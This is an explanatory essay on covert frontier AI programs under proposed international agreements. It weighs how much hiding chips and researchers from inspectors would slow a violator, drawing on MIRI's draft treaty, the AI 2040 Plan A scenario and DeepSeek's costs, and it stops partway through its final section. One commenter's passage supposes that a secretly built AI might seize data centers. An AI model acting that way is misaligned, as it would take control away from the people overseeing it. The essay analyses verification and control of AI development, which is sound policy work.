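# The Cost of Hiding a Frontier AI Program, and Whether Driving AI Development Underground Reduces Risk

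## What a covert AI program is and what it must hide

A covert AI program is an effort to develop artificial intelligence whose existence or true purpose its sponsors hide from other governments or from inspectors. The subject comes up mainly in discussions of treaties. Some researchers want states to agree on limits to frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems that exist at a given time, but a state could cheat. It could sign the agreement, declare its large data centers and let inspectors in, while keeping a small share of its chips undeclared and continuing to train AI on them. The main questions are how much capability or time the state would lose by hiding the program, and whether a slow program that nobody can watch would be more or less dangerous than a fast one in plain view.

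No agreement of this kind exists, so there are no violations to study. The evidence on both questions is mostly modeling, along with analogies to secret weapons programs, and is weaker than a documented case would be.

The covert penalty is the capability or time that a program loses because it must stay hidden, compared with the same actor working openly. If a country would trail the moving frontier by two years working openly but trails it by three working in secret, its covert penalty is the one-year difference. The penalty doesn't include hardships that a violator would face without secrecy. Export controls on chips, for example, hurt a country outside an agreement whether or not it hides anything.

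Part of the penalty is easy to calculate. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently the hardware and algorithms use it. Suppose (the figures are invented) that secrecy leaves a program with a tenth of the chips it could otherwise have had, and that the awkward way it must arrange them halves their useful output. The program then has a twentieth of the effective compute it would otherwise have had. Converting that loss into months or years of delay requires an assumption about how strongly AI progress depends on compute.

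A program whose existence is secret also differs from a known company that keeps its work secret. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained of AI projects "hoarding their secrets" for competitive reasons. Companies do keep models unreleased and methods unpublished. But because OpenAI's existence is public, it can order chips by the hundred thousand, connect to the grid and advertise for engineers, and it conceals only what the chips compute. A program whose existence is secret has to disguise or forgo each of those things. A declared data center that does forbidden work alongside the permitted kind is an intermediate case. It counts as covert because its true purpose is hidden, but its chips and power supply are declared, so it only has to hide the forbidden work from auditors.

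### The inputs and the traces they leave

Frontier AI requires chips, electricity, data, algorithms and skilled people. Developers use the chips mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until the model performs well on its data, while inference means running the finished model. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses.

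The usual unit for AI hardware is the H100-equivalent, the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, which was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, rates each chip by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. These ratings are based on chip specifications, and real performance can differ.

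Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were already running. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and during 2025 it split its computing about evenly between serving customers and research and development. Most of the research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training runs. A covert program with only enough hidden chips for one large training run would therefore not have enough for the experiments needed to design it.

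Individual AI data centers have become very large. Epoch AI estimated that the largest by computing power in May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, had about 760,000 H100-equivalents, and projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would have about 1.1 million in July. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first, which Amazon operates for Anthropic, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment alone. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. A hidden program might hope for a site closer in size to Huawei's in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists at 81,000 H100-equivalents, 170 megawatts, and a capital cost of $6.4 billion.

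Buildings on this scale are hard to miss. Epoch AI finds them through company announcements, news reports, permits and satellite images, and often estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment visible outside. It reports that about 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Sites under about 100 megawatts are harder to find. By September 2026, Epoch's public map, *AI data centers*, covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing. This is mixed evidence about how easy AI computing is to find. Epoch, a private group working largely from open sources, has located nearly half of the total. It has not located the rest, but it concentrates on large new facilities and has no power to demand records.

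Governments would have that power, and the chips themselves are the best place to use it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart recommended that states check on one another by tracking chips through their supply chain rather than searching for secret buildings. They wrote the report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards very advanced AI as an extinction risk. They argued that covert data centers may be difficult to detect, and that it may become possible to run several modest sites as one, whereas AI chips come out of a narrow supply chain that states can monitor. Chip ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing in late 2025. Knowing who owns a chip gives an inspector somewhere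 to start, but it does not show what the chip is doing or for whom, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

Data and algorithms leave much fainter traces. Much training text comes from the public web, and a better training method may be a few pages of mathematics. Friedman, a critic of AI treaties, acknowledges in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that large data centers, chip production and power infrastructure are more observable than ordinary software development. If anything gives secret research away, it is the people doing it. They have colleagues and careers, and some have consciences, which is why Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work for a wide range of rules.

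### Two proposed agreements

Most analysis of covert AI programs assumes one of two proposed agreements, which would pose different obstacles to a cheater.

MIRI's draft is stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks), potentially for decades. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

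An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second at peak. At half that speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. A data center with a million H100-equivalents would reach 10^24 in under twenty minutes, so the ban would apply well below today's frontier. It would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

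The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea". They justify this by pointing to algorithmic progress, the discovery of methods that achieve the same capability with less computing. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years, and anyone could train it without asking permission. They think research limits are enforceable because few people have the relevant skills, "likely only thousands or tens of thousands".

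They concede that placing the main limits on training is a weakness. They write that once somebody has a model that can automate much of AI research, controls would have to cover inference as well and would become more invasive. That may happen soon. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

The other proposal comes from Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario "AI 2040: Plan A" in July 2026. It describes, year by year, a monitored slowdown that the group recommends but does not predict, with superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains how the plan would work. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing chips through customer records,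 and move them all into data centers that each side can audit. The planners expect to miss about 1.5% of existing chips, which they think would need more than a decade to become decisive. AI development continues in the audited centers under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together until the mid-2030s, when they pause at about the level of top human experts.

Under MIRI's draft, the lawful frontier almost stops advancing. A hidden program that makes any progress is therefore catching up, and its lag is best measured by the time it needs to reach some fixed, dangerous level of capability. Under Plan A, the lawful projects keep advancing with nearly all of the world's chips, and Kokotajlo argues that a covert project using the remaining chips could not move fast enough to beat them.

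The two plans also treat knowledge in opposite ways. MIRI would have states suppress frontier research. Plan A would slow algorithmic progress but make developers publish how they train their models, so that outsiders can spot dangerous work. A covert program could read those publications too. One reader of the AI Futures Project announcement objected that Plan A has no penalties for sharing new discoveries among researchers. He considered such penalties the most effective way to slow development.

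Neither plan is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs does not yet exist, and the Plan A team gives something like its proposal a 5–20% chance. The monitoring technology is not ready either. Astral Codex Ten allows one to two years to prepare it, and in 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of development.

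### Who might break an agreement

Planners worry most about cheating by a great power inside the agreement. Scher and Thiergart design their checks against "sophisticated and well-resourced" states, and Kokotajlo's team wrote a side scenario in which the Chinese government runs a covert project on smuggled chips. Such a state has its own engineers and power stations, and perhaps its own chip factories, and it controls the territory where inspectors work. It also takes part in the lawful work. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement pointed out that if American and Chinese officials sit in each other's laboratories, both governments will learn of any breakthrough, and either could then use it in secret. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They also think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist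 today, which is an argument for signing early.

A state outside the agreement isn't bound by it, but would hide its program to escape sanctions or the more forceful disruption that MIRI's draft holds in reserve. Much of its delay would come from being denied chips, not from secrecy. Sources disagree about how much such states matter. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped alone, without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest country would catch up with the current frontier in perhaps a couple of years. Astral Codex Ten regards including other countries as a nice gesture that "isn't strictly necessary", because none of them can do much with AI. Both views could be right at different times, since chips spread and algorithms improve.

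A company or a criminal group is in the weakest position because it has to hide from its own government, which can search premises and question staff, and it has no state budget. (A company cheating with its government's approval is a case of state cheating.) Spreading the work over many small computers has not yet made up for these disadvantages. The largest successful decentralized training run has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, and even that run used specialized AI chips. Kokotajlo therefore sees no need to track down laptops or a startup's few servers. But Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms keep improving at the historical rate, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them.

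## The view that concealment slows a violator by years

Aaron Scher, one of the four drafters of MIRI's treaty, wrote a post for MIRI answering the common objection that countries would simply cheat. He expects inspectors to miss some chips and some forbidden research, but he thinks what they miss would be too little to support a serious attempt at superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo's team shares this view, though it wants a very different agreement. In their summary of Kokotajlo's interview, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report his view that about 99% of the computing relevant to AI sits in large data centers that governments could declare, which would leave little for a covert project.

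### From scarce inputs to lost years

The argument begins with chips, because frontier AI takes thousands of them and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of sites could therefore count most new AI chips as they come off the line. Scher suggests cameras and spot checks at successive stages of production, including a check that the factory disposes of its defective parts. He admits that China's emerging domestic chip industry complicates this.

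Chips already sold are harder to find, since they have left the factories where inspectors could count them. Scher and colleagues would look for them by combining supply records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence work and inspections. They care about the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because 100,000 hidden chips can do the same work whether the rest of the world has ten million or a billion. They therefore reject monitoring only new chips and waiting for the old stock to become a trivial share of the total. Scher guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection, but he expects the number to fall as hidden chips burn out and inspectors keep looking.

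Skilled people are scarce too. The top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, and MIRI cites a common belief that frontier progress depends on a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds. A state can keep track of a few hundred people. Scher would also put auditors inside the organizations that used to do the research. OpenAI, for example, would become a company that only builds products from existing models, and American and Chinese auditors would have enough access to confirm it. He notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. The analogy is loose, since those inspectors monitor a physical plant and an AI auditor would be looking for ideas.

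One reader asked Scher what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from hiring defectors and buying up all the idle chips. Scher replied that chips would have a strong legal market, because the treaty lets owners keep running today's models under monitoring. He added that few people have the know-how and that most of them would face heavy social pressure not to defect, but he still called the problem "non-trivial".

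A covert program would have only the chips and people that inspectors had missed, and the two shortages would compound. Suppose its hidden chips supply a hundredth of the computing that a dangerous model would take today (the fraction is invented for illustration), and it can't get more. Its algorithms would have to become 100 times more efficient. At the historical threefold improvement a year, that would take a little over four years. Suppose the program also lacks good researchers, and its algorithms improve only a third as fast, which is Scher's gut estimate for the whole field without its top 500 people. It would then take more than twelve years to reach that fixed level of capability.

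The chip shortage should also slow research, since experiments need chips, but the evidence for this effect is weaker. Scher cites an early study which found that about two-thirds of the recent AI innovations it examined took less computing power to develop than 16 H100s provide. By that measure, chip controls alone would block only about a third of algorithmic progress. Scher responds that many ideas which work in small experiments still need testing at scale. Under the treaty, anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips would have to show inspectors the code, and an unapproved technique would be evidence of forbidden research. A covert program could therefore run its large tests only on its own hidden chips.

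A slow program must also stay hidden for longer. If spies, inspectors and defectors together have a 10% chance of exposing a program in any one year, it has about an 80% chance of staying hidden for two years, but only about a 28% chance of staying hidden for twelve. This calculation assumes the same risk every year, which probably overstates the chance of exposure, since a program that survives its first few years may be good at hiding. But the risk could also rise with time. In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one participant noted that turnover among leaders and staff brings in new people who might object or leak, and that intelligence agencies' efforts accumulate. Another put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, but didn't explain how he reached that figure.

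### Denial and punishment

Scher uses a MIRI colleague's definition of deterrence as "the imposition of costs on some action to make it less attractive". Its two forms are deterrence by denial, which makes the action likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens a severe penalty for trying it.

MIRI's draft relies on both. Its punishments start with diplomacy and sanctions, and Scher thinks frightened governments would even risk military retaliation to destroy another country's AI infrastructure. Plan A also includes a threat, which its planners call mutually assured compute destruction. The United States and China could each destroy the other's data centers, but would lose their own in return.

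*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, describes a weakness in threats of this kind. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air. Nothing comparable would show that an AI program had become dangerous, and the decision to retaliate might depend on a panel of experts who disagree. The critique adds that a government might use the threat for unrelated reasons, for instance because its own economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's. Concealment makes the problem worse, because a government can't retaliate against a program it doesn't know about.

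The covert penalty is a form of denial, and it doesn't depend on anyone being caught. A would-be violator has to weigh the value of success, multiplied by the chance of achieving it undetected, against the cost of the program plus the expected punishment. If the chance of detection is zero, so is the expected punishment, but the program still has too few chips and researchers. The shortage lowers its chance of success, raises its costs and delays any success. Inspectors can therefore hinder a hidden program without ever finding it, if their counting keeps most of the chips out of it.

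However, denial deters only governments that expect it to work. Leaders who underestimate the penalty may start a program anyway, and the penalty would then slow them without having deterred them. Leaders who think superintelligence would let them dominate the world may also fund a program with a small chance of success because the prize would be so large. Scher would reply that leaders who accept MIRI's view of the danger see no prize, because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone, including them. But a participant in the AI Futures Project discussion argued that even two governments that fear superintelligence could each gain power from an AI somewhat stronger than the treaty allowed, so each would have a reason to cheat.

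### Why Plan A grows through computing

Delay hurts a violator more if lawful projects are advancing, which is one reason Plan A allows AI to keep improving. The plan is for most of this improvement to come from more chips and as little as possible from better algorithms.

The lawful projects' lead over a covert one depends on how many times more chips they have and how many times more efficient their algorithms are. The covert program can copy much of what the lawful projects publish about algorithms, but it can't copy their chips. If the lawful projects become ten times more powerful by installing ten times as many chips, the covert program gains nothing and their lead over it grows tenfold. If they instead publish an algorithm that is ten times more efficient, the covert program can copy it and become ten times more powerful too, which brings it that much closer to any fixed level of danger.

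*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an example from the scenario at length. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, meaning AI that keeps learning on the job from small amounts of data. The breakthrough would be worth a lot of money, but it would also be "a huge gift" to any covert projects and would undermine safety tests done before a model's release. The American and Chinese presidents shout at each other over the phone and eventually ban it.

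In the scenario, planners pause AI about a year before a race would have produced superintelligence. One reader was baffled that a covert Chinese project would then take more than ten years to get there, even though it could read all the published research. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that computing power is a key driver of progress, and that the covert project has about half a million H100-equivalents in a world with some 200 million. He acknowledged that leaked algorithms could undermine this delay, and said that limiting such leaks was one of the main reasons for scaling through chips.

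It isn't clear that governments could slow algorithmic progress. The planners expect compulsory publication to help, because companies have less reason to pay for discoveries that rivals can copy at once, an effect they call "a feature, not a bug". But according to one commenter, a member of the team conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation rather than transparency. A skeptic in the same discussion doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two. He imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training dataset. American officials would take months to work out that it concealed a real advance, and by then several other companies would have copied it.

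That skeptic preferred to dismantle the chip supply chain altogether, arguing that governments are better at controlling physical objects. A member of the AI Futures Project thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that if lawful AI development stopped, a covert project with 100,000 chips could spend the 2030s improving its algorithms. It could end up a few years from automating AI research, with no lawful project ahead of it. Under Plan A, the same chips would give it little advantage. The skeptic answered that a winner in a world without large data centers or robot factories would have to build them first, and other countries would notice. Under Plan A they would already exist, and a secretly built AI might find a way to seize some of them. The AI Futures Project member did not think it was obvious how this would turn out.

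More chips also make it more dangerous if the deal breaks down. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that if the race resumed after several years of growth, it could involve ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. He therefore wants the data centers built under the deal to be destroyed if the deal collapses.

### What the view assumes

Nearly all of this depends on political will. Scher says he is asking whether verification would work if governments adopted it. He expects that if leaders come to share even a fraction of MIRI's fear, they will adopt it, spend billions on it, and impose harsher methods where gentle ones fail. He compares the effort to America's mobilization in the Second World War. He may be right about governments that are truly afraid, but the prediction of a large penalty then assumes a determined coalition. A half-hearted one would leave more chips and people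 unaccounted for.

The view also assumes that an agreement starts early, before AI hardware spreads further and governments build secret facilities. Even then, the declared chips would still exist, and a state could stop hiding, seize the ones on its territory and race to build superintelligence. The covert penalty would not slow that state, because it would no longer be hiding. Scher and colleagues concede that the breakout time might be too short for others to react. Destroying the chips and the factories could extend it to a decade or more, but their proposal keeps both so that people can go on using existing AI.

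This view also depends on the assumption that AI will keep needing enormous amounts of computing. The threefold yearly improvement is an average, and progress sometimes jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut computing needs by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the average rate. Another such jump might come with little warning. An approach to AI outside deep learning might need far less computing from the start, and Scher and colleagues say the agreement would not withstand one that succeeded.

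Scher also writes in the MIRI post that his team has no good working definition of the research it wants to restrict and has not decided how to verify the restrictions. He takes seriously the complaint that a halt would leave governments "flying blind". Without frontier research of their own, they could not tell what a covert program with a given number of chips might achieve, and their uncertainty would grow with each decade. To find out, international authorities could run a supervised "shadow" project, using only as many chips as they thought a violator had. Scher is unsure whether this would be sensible testing or a way for the authorities to "chase a ghost off of a cliff".

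Scher's largest concession is that widely available AI systems able to do AI research on their own "would hurt many plans", and he gives this as one of the main reasons to sign an agreement soon. His argument that experts are scarce works only while research needs people. When he wrote the post, he did not believe that AI systems were good enough to drive progress. By July 2026, Kokotajlo was complaining to Rodriguez and Cox that AI companies were automating their own jobs before everyone else's. A covert program with AI systems that could do the research would not need to lure away any of the few hundred experts whom inspectors were watching. It could run AI researchers on its hidden chips, and only the shortage of chips would still hold it back.

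## The view that the cost of hiding is small and falling

Critics of this argument doubt that a shortage of chips would hold a determined violator back for long. Some think secrecy already does little to set a program back, because a few thousand chips and a few hundred good researchers might be enough to stay near the frontier. Others predict that the computing needed for any given capability will keep falling, so a setback that is large today will shrink. Several supporters of a ban accept this prediction but reject the claim that the setback is already small.

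The skeptics give different reasons. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, argues that better algorithms, weak enforcement and a growing gray market undermine the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, thinks a working moratorium would require worldwide surveillance of computing. Some readers of Plan A worry about a new learning algorithm that needs little hardware. Much of the evidence comes from export controls and applies imperfectly to an international agreement, because a country under export controls has no duty to admit inspectors, while a state cheating on an agreement would have them on its territory.

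### What DeepSeek spent

The usual example of success on a small budget is DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory that released its R1 model in January 2025. Soon afterward, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a single day. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the low cost figure to DeepSeek's own paper on V3, the model on which it built R1. Training V3 took 2,788,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Two thousand H800s could do the work in about two months.

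The $5.6 million covers only the final training run of V3, not the earlier experiments, the salaries or the purchase of the chips. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher whom CSIS quotes, calls counting only the final run "a very unhelpful way to estimate actual cost". By mid-2022 DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had reportedly bought more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s and spent about $180 million on two data centers. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that the two companies had about 50,000 newer Nvidia chips and had spent $1.63 billion on servers alone. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources, and its estimate includes hardware that the hedge fund may have used for trading. But even the reported $180 million is about thirty times the price of the V3 run, so $5.6 million would not have paid for the whole program.

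A covert program that already knew which run to do might therefore copy V3 with a few thousand chips. If it had to work out the method itself, it would need closer to DeepSeek's whole stock. It might be able to hide that many too. Most of the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate are H20s, which are much slower than H100s, so the total is well under 50,000 H100-equivalents, and Scher guesses that inspectors would miss between 10,000 and 500,000. A pause looks enforceable only while the largest computation a violator needs takes more than a certain number of chips. *Is a pause enforceable?*, which summarizes a 2026 paper, puts that threshold at roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, though active concealment might raise it. Ten thousand H800s would finish the V3 run in under twelve days.

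But R1 was comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, and the frontier has moved a long way since then. DeepSeek also wasn't hiding. It published its methods and released its models under its own name, and for about a year Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia chips so similar to the restricted ones that, according to CSIS, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling. DeepSeek worked under export controls, not in secret, so its success doesn't show how much secrecy would have hindered the same team.

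The DeepSeek case does show that a good team can adapt to poor hardware. The analyst Ben Thompson pointed out that many of DeepSeek's improvements suit chips with slow connections between them, which was the H800's main handicap. A covert program short of hardware would have the same reason to economize. Western researchers have since reproduced some of the results, so the gains were real, but CSIS considers them in line with the existing trend. Its analysts were surprised that a Chinese laboratory had made them.

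### States and cartels

An authoritarian state could start with far more than DeepSeek had. In 2022 four other Chinese companies owned as many A100s as High-Flyer did. A government could order companies like these to pool their chips, assign its best engineers to the project and reuse existing industrial sites. If only a few hundred people drive frontier progress, as MIRI suggests, the government might need to recruit only a few hundred. DeepSeek's technical team appears to have trained almost entirely in China, so Beijing would not have to hire researchers away from American companies.

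But pooling doesn't create chips. If companies have already declared theirs, a government that takes 10,000 of them leaves a gap in the records, so it would have to divert them before anyone counted them. Large sites are also conspicuous. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about MIRI's draft treaty, said that one H100 uses about as much power as an average home. A site with 50,000 of them would draw as much as a medium-sized or large town. He called big data centers "probably pretty detectable" but said that smaller ones were much harder to find. For those, he relies partly on owners obeying a law requiring them to report their chips, which helps little if the government itself is cheating.

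Criminal groups are part of this argument because bans create smugglers. *The economics of compute export controls* draws on trade economics to argue that the wider the gap a barrier opens between domestic and foreign prices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Its example is American Prohibition, which made smuggling alcohol hugely profitable. A strict AI agreement might make smuggling undeclared chips similarly profitable.

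But a hidden program also needs people who know how to use the chips, and Scher told the reader who worried about drug cartels that few people do. High-Flyer's history supports him. The fund had about 100 AI chips in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and more than 10,000 by 2022, so it had years of practice at running large clusters before it founded DeepSeek in 2023. A cartel would have to acquire that experience or hire people who had it. A cartel seems more likely to sell chips to a state's covert program than to run its own. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one participant could not think of anyone other than the United States or China who might attempt a project with 100,000 hidden chips.

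### Why the penalty may shrink

The skeptics have a better case about the future. According to CSIS, AI models that needed huge facilities have repeatedly been able to run on one chip or an ordinary laptop within a few years. Even people who want the strictest controls expect this to continue. *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per person. But it concedes that the period when building AI takes enormous computing power "won't last forever", and gives this as one reason to ban the research as well.

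Some of the tools for enforcing an agreement may arrive too late. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists more efficient algorithms among the main threats to controlling AI through hardware. It cites an estimate that meters built into AI chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of roughly 400 to 6,500 by then. Inspectors could start counting chips before the meters are ready, and an agreement might slow algorithmic research. Even so, today's estimates of the covert penalty may not hold for a decade.

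Cheaper hardware would add to the effect. One reader of the AI Futures Project's plan assumed that chips and software each improve by a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade. At that rate, an AI system that cost $1 billion at the start of a five-year pause would cost $1 million to $10 million by the end. Governments could slow progress in chips more easily than in software, since new chips need factories. Another participant suggested banning research into more efficient chips.

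The usual reply is that a more efficient method also helps the permitted projects, which have far more chips to use it on. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that companies put all their efficiency gains into training smarter models. Epoch AI has estimated, in figures that CSIS cites, that algorithms improve threefold a year while available computing grows 4.6-fold. If a covert program got all the new algorithms but no new chips, its effective computing power would triple each year, while that of the permitted projects would grow nearly fourteenfold. The covert program would fall further behind the frontier, though it would still get closer to any fixed level of capability.

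This reply suits Plan A but does little for MIRI's draft, under which permitted projects could not use a better algorithm to pull ahead.

### A method that needs far less hardware

If the need for computing falls gradually, governments have time to tighten their limits. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement fears a sudden fall. He thinks researchers may well discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and cites Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, as agreeing. The human brain shows that such efficiency is physically possible, since it runs on about 20 watts, a small fraction of what a single H100 draws.

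However, we can't tell from the brain's efficiency when anyone will learn to copy it. Researchers have borrowed ideas from the brain for decades, and sudden jumps that let a small amount of hardware match the frontier have been rare. Even the transformer, which reduced the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, would not have been enough for a program with a hundredth of the computing it needed. The program would still have had only about a fourteenth, and would have needed at least two more jumps of that size. This record is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a period when people did nearly all of the research. AI systems that do research might find such jumps more often.

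Another commenter dismissed the danger from small laboratories, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. This seems to conflict with the study Scher cites, which found that most recent innovations took little computing to develop. Both could be true, because researchers may discover a technique in a small experiment but get most of its benefit only in a large training run. A covert program could then make the discovery but lack the chips to get that benefit. A truly brain-like method might be an exception, since the fear is that it would work well at small scale.

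A third reader first argued that an AI as adaptable as a human brain would still be limited if it were too small. He withdrew the point when he noticed that Plan A holds back algorithms while the supply of chips grows. A breakthrough that everyone had missed would then have a much larger effect, because it could run on many more chips. Most of those chips would belong to permitted projects, so the violator might not gain the most, but the sudden jump in capability could be dangerous whoever had it. The commenter who feared an efficient algorithm puts the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even if only Washington and Beijing had such an algorithm.

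### Mueller's objection

Mueller's argument is mostly about politics. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) restates it in response to Anthropic's call for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. It argues that an effective moratorium would need the cooperation of every government and every firm in the computer industry. Countries such as the United States, China, Russia and India would not trust each other enough to stop, would not want rivals inspecting their advanced technology, and would have strong reasons to defect. Even if inspectors could reliably detect cheating, nobody could force a large state to comply. Because computing is too general a technology to control for one purpose, a pause that worked would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide" (ICT is information and communications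 technology).

None of this shows that a covert program would make fast progress. Mueller's point about enforcement weakens deterrence by punishment, but a shortage of chips slows a violator whether or not anyone punishes it. His point about distrust is more serious, because inspectors can't create the shortage unless governments let them in. When the Internet Governance Project promoted a neutral international body for identifying the source of cyberattacks, it similarly found that getting rival states to commit was much harder than knowing what to build.

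Supporters of an agreement reply that they don't need to control computing in general. Ansari argues that specialized chips are a better target than data or algorithms because large training runs use a lot of power, governments can restrict access to the chips, and the amount of computing is measurable. Mueller would probably consider even controls on specialized chips excessive, since he argues in *The Myth of AGI* that the fears behind such proposals rest on fallacies. Someone who thinks superintelligence could kill everyone will accept far more surveillance than he would.

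How much surveillance an agreement needs also depends on the hardware. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* warns that knowledge "cannot be uninvented" once it has spread, and favors controlling the most dangerous uses of AI over trying to stop its development. A reader of the AI Futures Project's plan similarly pointed out that American attempts to restrict cryptography exports in the 1990s failed because ideas leak. But chips are physical objects that inspectors can check, as they do nuclear material. He concluded that the whole plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need a lot of computing, and that governments should treat any sign that this is changing as their main warning. If ordinary computers became powerful enough for dangerous AI, inspectors would have to monitor those too, and a working pause would start to resemble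 the one Mueller describes.

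## The view that hidden programs are more dangerous than open ones

Some critics of an AI agreement think secret work would be more dangerous than the open work it replaced. They could accept that hiding would delay a violator by years and still expect the agreement to raise the risk of catastrophe.

### Who makes the objection

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely in three ways, one of which was "pushing capabilities research underground". She thought countries had strong reasons to refuse an international agreement, or to "sign it while covertly continuing AI research". She also expected illegal labs to appear in countries that paused, and wrote that they "would presumably put much less emphasis on safety than legal ones".

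Belrose says "presumably" and offers no evidence for this claim. She also thought a global pause was so unlikely that she made her predictions for a pause by one or more Western countries. Much of the careless work she feared would therefore have moved abroad and continued openly. She also opposes a global pause, but mainly because she thinks the government needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

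People who want a pause take the objection seriously. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international treaty, concedes in *Mitigating pause failures* that AI development above a banned threshold "might go underground". It also warns that if one country paused alone, a "non-cooperative actor" might be the first to build AI as generally capable as humans. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, supports restraint, but he accepts in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that some efforts at restraint could do more harm than good, for instance by giving up ground to authoritarian governments.

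Dario Amodei, who wants companies to slow down, makes a related argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A rival that openly ignored a pause would worry him too, so his argument doesn't depend on secrecy.

### How secrecy could make a program less safe

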